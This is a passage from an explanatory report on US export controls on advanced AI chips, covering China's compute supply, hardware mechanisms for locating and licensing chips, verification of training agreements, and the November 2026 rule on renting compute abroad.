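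TSMC physically held all of those dies but did not know who the real customer was, because a designer sends a factory its design as a file and a front company can send the same file. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by telling factories to presume that any advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise.

The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A designer headquartered outside a set of trusted countries now needs the bureau's approval, and Holland & Knight note that this applies to companies in Israel as well as China. TSMC and Samsung halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

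### How many chips China can make itself

If China could make enough good chips, the US controls would lose most of their effect. Estimates of its output vary greatly, partly because they measure different things.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity to make dies for Huawei's Ascend AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. But the same factories also make chips for phones and other products, and every Ascend processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which SemiAnalysis considers the real bottleneck.

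Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main chip, the 910C, in 2026. Each 910C is around four-fifths as fast as an H100, so the planned output equals about 480,000 H100s. The Commerce Department approved nearly twice that much American compute for China in six months.

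Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production combined. The H20 accounted for about 220,000 of these, which leaves at most a million from domestic production. Capacity on the scale SemiAnalysis describes had not yet become computing power in use.

Demand for foreign chips may also last. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. It names two bottlenecks for Chinese chips: the controls on chipmaking equipment, which make large-scale production more expensive, and unstable, poorly documented software.

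Nobody outside China seems to have a reliable count of the AI chips in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* could only express hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible one.

### China's own choke points

China dominates the supply of several metals that electronics and weapons makers need. It produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics, and much of its germanium, which goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. It is also a leading producer of antimony, which ammunition makers use.

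China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and added antimony a year later. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Commerce Department announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of all three metals to the United States. It suspended the ban for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. In November 2026 it extended the suspension only to 27 January 2027, so the ban could soon return. The licensing system stayed in place throughout, so China could still slow or refuse shipments.

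These controls put less direct pressure on AI than the American ones do, because AI processors are mostly silicon. They target the wider electronics industry and the US armed forces. Buyers can also get around them much as they get around chip controls, because a firm in a third country can resell a metal as easily as a server. After the ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply. Higher prices also give other countries a reason to build refineries, just as US controls give Huawei a larger home market. In both cases, new suppliers take years to develop, so each government can do the other considerable harm in the meantime.

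### Doing more with fewer chips

Chip controls lose their effect as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about threefold a year. A newer estimate is about sixfold a year, and others range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

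To see what is at stake, suppose that a country can use only a tenth as much compute for training as the leader, but learns every new method at once. The time it would need to match the leader's present model depends on the rate of progress:

- at 3 times a year, about 25 months
- at 6 times a year, about 15 months
- at 16 times a year, about 10 months
- at 60 times a year, just under 7 months

Ho and colleagues based their estimate on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. The highest figures measure how quickly cheaper models catch up with a level already reached. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the leading model's answers, so they progress faster than developers at the frontier. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular tests, which would exaggerate the gains. The speed of catching up still matters most to a government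 trying to delay a rival, even if some of it comes from copying.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects more broadly that US policy wrongly assumes that danger to national security grows with the compute used to train large language models. A hostile state can use specialised data and widely available hardware to train a system that guides drones or finds targets, and controls on the best chips do little to stop that. The paper also argues that compute thresholds are easy to renegotiate when political priorities change, because officials have no settled definition of a weaponised AI system. The H200, for example, went from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, although the chip had not changed.

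The usual reply, that efficiency also helps whoever has more chips, is persuasive about which country will lead. If a new method makes every chip three times as productive, a country with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective compute. It can also run more experiments, so it is likely to find the next method first. But the reply doesn't address the point *The LLM Mirage* makes about specialised weapons, which a country may be able to develop with a modest number of chips and without a lead.

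A large stock of chips also matters after training. Suppose a rival matches last year's best American model with a tenth of the compute. It still needs chips for every copy it runs, and with a tenth as many chips it can serve fewer customers or run fewer AI agents for research and hacking. More efficient methods also reduce the compute needed to run each copy, but for both sides. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses an AI ability long after the country has acquired it.

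## Can rules be enforced on chips after they have been sold?

A government has two ways to keep some control over chips after they are sold. First, because chips run software, their maker can build in a way to query them, or make them depend on permission that someone has to renew. Second, large numbers of chips need a building, a power supply and cooling equipment, which outsiders can see.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

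The simplest question is where a chip is. Researchers propose answering it by timing the chip's replies to a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the time taken limits how far the chip can be from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. A satellite-navigation receiver would be a poor way to locate the chip because the chip's holder could feed it a false signal.

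*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres, which fits a data centre in southern Malaysia. A chip on China's Hainan island, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would need at least 20 milliseconds to reply.

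Real replies take longer than this minimum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) attributes the extra delay to indirect routes and congested networks, and suggests combining measurements from several landmark servers.

A chip's holder can delay its reply to a location check but can't make it arrive sooner. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one is little evidence that it is far away. This means a regulator can't use the test to show that a chip is in China. It can only require regular proof that the chip is somewhere permitted, and investigate when that proof stops.

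The test locates a chip more precisely when landmark servers are nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one of Nvidia's B200 chips to within 44 kilometres, but an older V100, with fewer servers nearby, only to within 270 kilometres. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres. The test also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip rented out over a network would pass.

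A thief who extracted the secret key could have another computer reply from a permitted place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes better physical protection for the key. To protect the owner's privacy, it also suggests having the chip measure the delay itself and report only that it is in a permitted area.

Location checks for AI chips had moved beyond theory by late 2026. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) mentions a rudimentary prototype on H100s. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies a chip's identity and location. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. But NVIDIA gave no start date, and according to Voltgrid News, the tool's signed identity reports work only on the company's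 two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

Nvidia says the data centre operator installs the software, so a smuggler would presumably leave it out. The software may be most useful as a condition of sale, because Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer whose chips stopped reporting. Such reports could have shown when each of Megaspeed's missing processors disappeared.

### Licences that run out

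A location check only provides information. A time-limited licence would let somebody stop the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that works as follows:

1. The chip holds an allowance, which falls as it computes.
2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority.
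3. The authority signs the number and returns it as a licence.
4. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed permanently in its circuits, and refills the allowance. The number is new each time, so an old licence can't be used again.
5. If no licence arrives, the allowance reaches zero and the chip stops working properly.

Petrie would put thousands of copies of this circuit on each chip, so that disabling one would achieve little. Each copy would need 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for defences against an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage. RAND, an American research institute, describes a milder scheme in which a chip without a valid licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

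An expiring licence would make a chip much more like rented compute. The buyer would possess the chip but could use it only while the licensing authority agreed. That authority would have power over the AI industry of every country that bought the chips. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones. One proposed remedy is to require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

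### Records of what a chip has done

A regulator might also want to know how much a chip has computed, and for what purpose. The H100 already counts its operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. A stronger proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip, signs a record of it, and erases its secret keys if someone breaks into the enclosure.

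A count of the operations that chips perform doesn't show which model they trained. Researchers have proposed "proof of training" to establish this. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks a few of these intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result matches the next. Checking a sample takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, but it exposes the weights, which are the developer's most valuable file. One suggestion is to run the checks on a neutral cluster that both sides trust.

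If the declared work accounts for all the computing that the chips did, they had no capacity left for a secret training run. This check works only if the inspectors know about all the chips.

### How ready the mechanisms are

The table shows Ansari's ratings of all 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some mechanisms appear more than once because a basic version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
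|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' usage and billing records; recognising AI training from such records when the provider cooperates; metering a building's power; analysing trade data; inspecting sites; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Recognising training that someone has disguised; know-your-customer checks; location checks in software; a registry of chips; signed reports from existing chip security features; limits on the size of networked clusters; full controls on chip production |
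| Requires research and development: plausible, but no working prototype | Metering computation on the chip; proving what software ran; proof of training; FlexHEG records; signed reports and location checks that resist strong attackers; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval; limits built into chips on how they connect |

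Ansari acknowledges that these are one researcher's judgements from published work. Chipmakers may have made more progress than they have published. NVIDIA's requirement, announced seven months later, suggests that software location checks are close to moving up a row.

The mechanisms that would let rival states check each other's training are mostly in the third row of the table. Nobody has built and attacked a working version of the leading designs for on-chip metering. No provably secure method for proof of training works at the scale of a leading model. The H100 can already prove what software ran on one chip, but training requires thousands of chips, and the feature did not yet work across several chips in the studies that Ansari reviews.

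Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to 4 years of development, then another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in December 2026 would take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chipmaking may have spread to countries that would not adopt the mechanisms. Ansari estimates that its present concentration will end between 2032 and 2036.

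Ansari argues that the enforcement mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. A company will usually comply if cheating costs more than complying, and current security techniques can counter most of the ways it could cheat. A state with a specialist laboratory could defeat the protection on a few chips but could hardly take apart thousands one by one. A more serious danger is that a state could corrupt the chip's design or the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. Between states, the realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence that an inspector can find later.

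### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether these chips have been diverted to places such as China. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December party leaders got the consent of the last senator they needed to keep it in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

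The Chip Security Act might not add anything new to the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year and asks for techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. The objection is sound, but the flexible wording avoids the mistake of requiring a mechanism that nobody has built.

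Chipmakers have disputed whether tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that tracking was feasible. He had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports his account, at least for its newest chips.

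Another objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give attackers another way in. China's internet regulator raised a related concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20 chip. Nvidia has denied that its products contain back doors, kill switches or spyware, as Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes.

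A location check can work without any ability to disable the chip, but a foreign buyer has to trust the maker's claim that the chip contains nothing beyond the check. Some FlexHEG researchers therefore recommend open-source designs for the monitoring processor, which outsiders could examine. Unless buyers have some such way to verify what a chip contains, each added control gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, even if the control works exactly as its makers claim.

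### What a data centre reveals from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling to match its power use. Much of the cooling equipment sits on the roof or beside the building, where satellite images show how many units there are and how big they are. Infrared images can show whether the units are giving off heat. Permits for backup generators and electrical substations can also be used to estimate the site's capacity, and import records may show what the operator bought.

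Estimating the number of chips from a site's power adds uncertainty. Amazon's 600-megawatt campus in Indiana could run about 470,000 H100s at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server. But the campus uses Amazon's own chips, which differ in power draw and speed. The operator may also not have filled the buildings yet, so power capacity sets an upper limit on the number of chips running.

High power use does not prove that chips are training AI, since climate models and financial simulations can also draw high power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would misclassify such work as AI training.

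Malaysia plans to collect some of this information directly from operators. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Fifty-five of 117 approved projects were operating. Johari said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them.

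He later narrowed the plan to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's Digital Ministry expected to bring a data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, and an analyst pointed out that a company that only rents out space and power may not know who uses the machines inside.

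A site's power use can help check an operator's declaration, although Tom's Hardware says it is "virtually impossible" to work out how many AI chips a site has from power use alone. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should draw nearly 13 megawatts at full load. If its meter never shows more than 5, the chips may be idle or may have left the country. If it shows 25, the site contains something undeclared, perhaps just ordinary servers. The authorities could use either result to decide where to send an inspector. Johari did not say whether they would inspect sites or require operators to give their chips' serial numbers.

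### Checking an agreed slowdown

If the leading AI states agreed to slow the development of more powerful models, each would want to verify that the others were complying. Their inspectors would have to find out how many chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for.

Counting new chips is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make the more advanced kinds in 2023, so a registry could start by recording chips as they leave the factory. Counting chips already in use is harder. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips in China alone has a range more than a million H100-equivalents wide, so a false declaration could be off by hundreds of thousands of chips without contradicting anything outsiders know.

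Inspectors could confirm the location of declared chips by visiting them, which needs no new technology, and could use signal-delay checks between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates signal-delay checks as highly feasible but fairly imprecise. Supporters of inspections often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with accounts of nuclear material. Its inspectors have an advantage because nuclear material is radioactive and can set off a detector at a border, whereas a chip that is switched off gives off nothing unusual.

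The hardest thing to check is how the chips are being used, because a slowdown would probably limit the training of new models while letting companies keep running existing ones, and the same chips can do both. In data centres that cooperate, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A limit on training also wouldn't stop developers from getting better results from a finished model by using more compute for each answer.

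A halt to building large data centres would be easier to verify than a limit on training, and could be verified much sooner. Satellite images and electricity data can show whether someone is building a chip factory or whether one has shut down, and the same methods could be used for data centres. Under such a halt, every country could still train on the chips it already had, so progress would slow only gradually.

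Another proposal, between these two, would let chips connect at high speed only within a small approved group, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it. Each group could still run finished models, but the groups together would struggle to train a very large one. No chip has such a limit yet, and better methods of training over slow connections would make it less effective.

### Training spread over many small sites

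Developers usually train a model in one place because the chips must constantly share results. In the standard method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, they average their changes to the model. For a model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, one set of changes is about 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, while the step may take only a few, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

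Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing anything. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines on different continents that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 160-second transfer would take up about 7% of the time. In 2025 Prime Intellect followed it with a 32-billion-parameter model, which it made by further training an existing model. That kind of training suits scattered machines because they spend most of their time generating practice answers and need to share little.

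Larger models are harder to train across separate sites. For a model with a trillion weights, each site would need to send about 2 terabytes at each exchange, which takes over four hours at 1 gigabit per second but less than three minutes at 100. The sites would therefore need much faster links, or would have to compress the data or exchange it less often. Less frequent exchanges let the sites' copies of the model diverge more, which can make the averaged model worse. Each site also needs enough memory to train the whole model. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so a trillion weights would take the memory of around 200 H100s.

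These limits still allow quite small sites. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. About 29,000 H100s could finish it in 100 days if they achieved 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. They would need some 37 megawatts, which could be split among 37 one-megawatt sites, none of which would stand out in a satellite image.

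The objection is therefore strong against methods that look for large buildings but much weaker against methods that count chips, because somebody still has to obtain 29,000 of them, and probably more to make up for slower communication. A registry would make it hard to obtain that many new chips. A state that already had several hundred thousand unregistered chips could easily use those instead, so the registry would have to cover existing chips as well as new ones.

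According to a study that Ansari cites, it is unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the best models. Ansari thinks that if the methods keep improving, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Someone might also hide a large run by renting chips from many providers at once. The computation that trained BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, would divide into 58 pieces of 10²² operations each. A provider that saw only one piece would have no reason to suspect a larger run unless providers compared their records.

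## Does control of chips reach those who only rent them?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that US rules barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them instead. It could sign a contract with a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data there, train a model and download the weights. Controls on shipping chips did not prevent this because no chip entered China. The United States has now tried to close this route with a rule that depends on who uses a chip's computing power, even if the chip was sold years earlier.

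### Why renting escaped the older rules

US export rules apply when somebody ships or transmits goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power does neither, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bureau also didn't count it as an export when a foreign customer used software on an American server, as long as the customer couldn't download it and received no code or licence key.

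The advice was more than thirteen years old when the first controls on AI chips began, and it stayed in place. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became regular members of the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review suggests that some of those chips may have gone on to China, but notes that smuggling was hardly necessary when a data centre could supply the same computing power within the law as the government then enforced it.

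The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) restricted chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule plainly covered servers that a Chinese company bought for its own data centre in Malaysia. It was much less clear whether the rule covered servers that a Malaysian company bought and then rented to a Chinese one, and much of the industry acted as though it did not.

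The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further by requiring a licence for advanced chips worldwide and setting limits that varied by country. After the industry and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security instead warned about data centres that train models for Chinese companies, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. Supplying such a data centre now counted as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A red flag obliges the seller to investigate but does not ban the sale.

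The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the government explicit power to restrict foreign adversaries' use of chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

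The US government has controlled remote use in one narrow case. Its January 2026 conditions for selling chips such as the H200 to China, published in the Federal Register, require the buyer to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. This requirement is part of a hardware licence, so it binds only companies that want the hardware.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Estimates of the compute that Chinese companies rent are even less certain than estimates of smuggling. One range runs from 670,000 H100-equivalents, which is about Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, to 9 million. Chinese companies can hardly have been renting 9 million by the end of 2025, because that would have been 60% of the world's total of roughly 15 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute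 by the end of 2027.

Cloud providers rarely publish their customer lists, so an outsider may know a site's power capacity but not who uses it. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its servers could run about 78,000 H100s. Chinese customers would have about 8,000 of those chips if they rented a tenth of them, and about 63,000 if they rented four-fifths.

The estimates also vary with whether researchers count a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese, count servers it owns as rented, and include buildings still under construction. Duration matters too, because renting 100,000 chips for three months provides only as much compute as renting 25,000 for a year. The Institute for Progress' forecast is even harder to compare with the others because it gives a share. If China makes or imports more chips of its own, the rented share falls even if Chinese companies rent as much as before.

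Renting chips abroad doesn't require a fast network connection. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips that the company had rented in Malaysia. The engineers planned to bring the finished model home, which would have been easy because even a model with a trillion weights takes up only about 2 terabytes and fits on one drive.

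Monitoring internet traffic would have revealed little about this operation, and customs officers would have found no chips. But the data centre's operator knew that somebody was renting 300 servers. If each held eight H100s, the company could use 2,400 chips with an aggregate TPP of 38 million, over three times the limit that the United States has since set.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which applies at once while the government collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual attribution as a sign that government departments disagreed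 about whether to issue the rule.

The rule also formally removes the Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its worldwide licence requirement for chips and its special exemptions, along with a control on model weights. For data centres, it replaces them with an end-use control. Before supplying advanced chips, or servers that contain them, a company has to work through these questions:

1. Are the chips going to a data centre outside the United States?
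2. Does that data centre provide, or will it provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo?
3. Does it provide that compute for anything other than commercial recommender systems?

A supplier needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that all three answers are yes, even when the data centre is in an allied country. The bureau reviews applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on how many it approves.

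The exemption for recommender systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these less of a threat to national security. To use the exemption, a supplier has to report the arrangement, and the data centre must not provide compute for anything that generates new content. Since the same chips can run a shop's recommendations and train a language model, somebody has to verify that the customer sticks to the declared use.

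### What the threshold means in chips

News reports have put the threshold at about 750 chips and at about 330, and both figures are right because they refer to different chips. The higher one, which The Vanguard USA relays, is for the H100 and H200, and the lower one is for the newer B200. Each comes from dividing 12 million by the chip's TPP, which the National Law Review estimates as follows.

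| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

The limit is a fixed amount of computing power, so it allows fewer chips with each generation. But more efficient training methods will let a customer do more within it.

The limit is very low by the standards of leading developers. Reaching it takes 95 eight-chip servers, which would use about 1 megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, the bureau told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

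The Diffusion Rule had let companies ship 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) to each customer per year without a licence. That was more than double the new threshold, but it limited annual shipments to a customer, whereas the new threshold limits the computing power that Chinese companies can access at a data centre.

TPP is also a measure of speed, so the threshold depends on how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long it uses them. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a day is over the limit, while one that rents 700 for a year is under it despite getting more than 300 times as much computing done. A limit in chip-hours would have reflected the amount of computing more closely, but a supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence before it ships anything, when nobody knows how many hours the customer will use.

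### Splitting a rental across data centres

The rule counts "linked data centres" together, because a threshold for one building would be easy to avoid by renting in several. Data centres are linked if they share computing resources and workloads as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough. A provider therefore can't escape the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two towns and running them as one system.

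Chinese companies could still rent small amounts of computing power from unrelated providers. This might suit a start-up, but it is a poor substitute for the present trade. To match even the lowest estimate of that trade, 670,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese customers would have to spread their rentals over more than 880 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit.

If a customer joined its small rentals into one training run over slow connections, the sites might well count as linked. But the rule requires each provider to check only its own customers, and according to the law firms' accounts, it does not set up any exchange of records that would let providers discover the link.

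### Chips that change their use

An export licence traditionally covers a shipment, but a data centre can change its customers long after the chips arrive. The rule addresses this by extending the term "transfer (in-country)", which export law already used for handing a controlled item to someone else within a foreign country. The bureau now also applies the term when an operator switches chips from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if the chips don't move.

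Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses the banks two years later, and offers 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese developer. The operator then needs a US government licence, even though the original sale was lawful. The requirement applies to whoever has the chips, including second-hand buyers. American cloud companies get no exception for their data centres abroad.

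Operators that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. The bureau cannot easily repossess chips in another country, so it threatens the operator's supply of new ones. This threat is serious for a growing cloud company but weak for an operator that has all the chips it wants.

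### Checking the customer's customer

The rule makes chip suppliers do much of the enforcement. A supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls each of its customers. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier has to resolve the doubt before going ahead. National Law Review advises suppliers to keep looking for changes after delivery.

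According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these checks also cover non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. A Singapore start-up with no Chinese shareholders could therefore bring a data centre over the limit if its main client is in Beijing. The supplier may be three or four contracts away from that client.

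### Which countries need licences

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to the five countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore, whatever the chips' use. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five new countries, as long as the supplier sends the bureau a monthly report naming the parties, the product and the quantity. The data centre control still applies if one of these companies rents large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

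The government has also warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or sanctions on individual companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security names five countries as new destinations in the Federal Register summary, and WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Katten list the same five. Holland & Knight adds a sixth, the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

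The confusion probably comes from an earlier change. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a favoured country group and out of two restricted ones, one of which carried the licence requirement for AI chips. That alone would have let chips flow there much more freely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the July rule therefore created an approval system for individual entities that want advanced chips. The UAE has its own restriction, but it isn't among the countries the November rule singles out for a high risk of diversion.

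### May the bureau regulate a service?

The bureau's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. WilmerHale doubt that the Act covers everything in the new rule, because parts of the rule appear to regulate computing services as well as chip exports. They also note that the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, so a court might reasonably ask why the bureau now considers the 2018 Act sufficient.

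In the rule, the bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. It has some basis for this, since end-use controls have long let the government refuse an export because of what the buyer will do with the goods. Requiring a licence for new chips on their way to a data centre with large Chinese customers fits that pattern well. Requiring one from an operator that already owns its chips and signs a new customer is harder to defend, because no chips move. The 90-day provision looks weakest, because it requires existing operators to get a licence without specifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

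The bureau also argues that the phrase "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered chips that a foreign data centre bought mainly to serve a Chinese company over a network. "Mainly" means that the company is the exclusive user or uses more than 50% of the data centre's total compute. On this reading, some rentals that companies considered lawful have violated the rule since 2023, and the bureau advises those companies to report themselves.

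The two controls overlap only partly. The table applies them to hypothetical rentals by one Chinese company, assuming that each data centre contains only one kind of chip.

| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Over the 2026 threshold? | Covered by the 2023 rule, as the bureau reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 H100s in Thailand | 9.5 million | No | Yes, at 60% |
| 2,000 of 20,000 H100s in Thailand | 31.7 million | Yes | No, at 10% |
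| 15,000 of 20,000 H100s in Thailand | 237 million | Yes | Yes, at 75% |
| 15,000 of 20,000 H100s in Texas | 237 million | Control doesn't apply | No, because nobody exported the chips |

Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments contestable, and the National Law Review openly mocks them. These objections are strong because the bureau had told companies for years that computing services fell outside its rules. In May 2025 it also described training for Chinese companies as a red flag, which would be an odd way to describe something already illegal. Still, the bureau's position has some merit. Its old advice concerned the service, while the 2023 rule concerned the shipment of hardware, and a company that ships 20,000 chips for the sole use of one Chinese developer can hardly deny knowing whom they are for. The bureau's case is stronger for such dedicated data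 centres than for an ordinary cloud with many customers.

As the last row of the table shows, the rule doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in the United States, because those chips haven't been exported. This gap is surprising because American courts and police could enforce a limit most easily there. The government does have other ways to restrict an American provider.

### What a provider can see and stop

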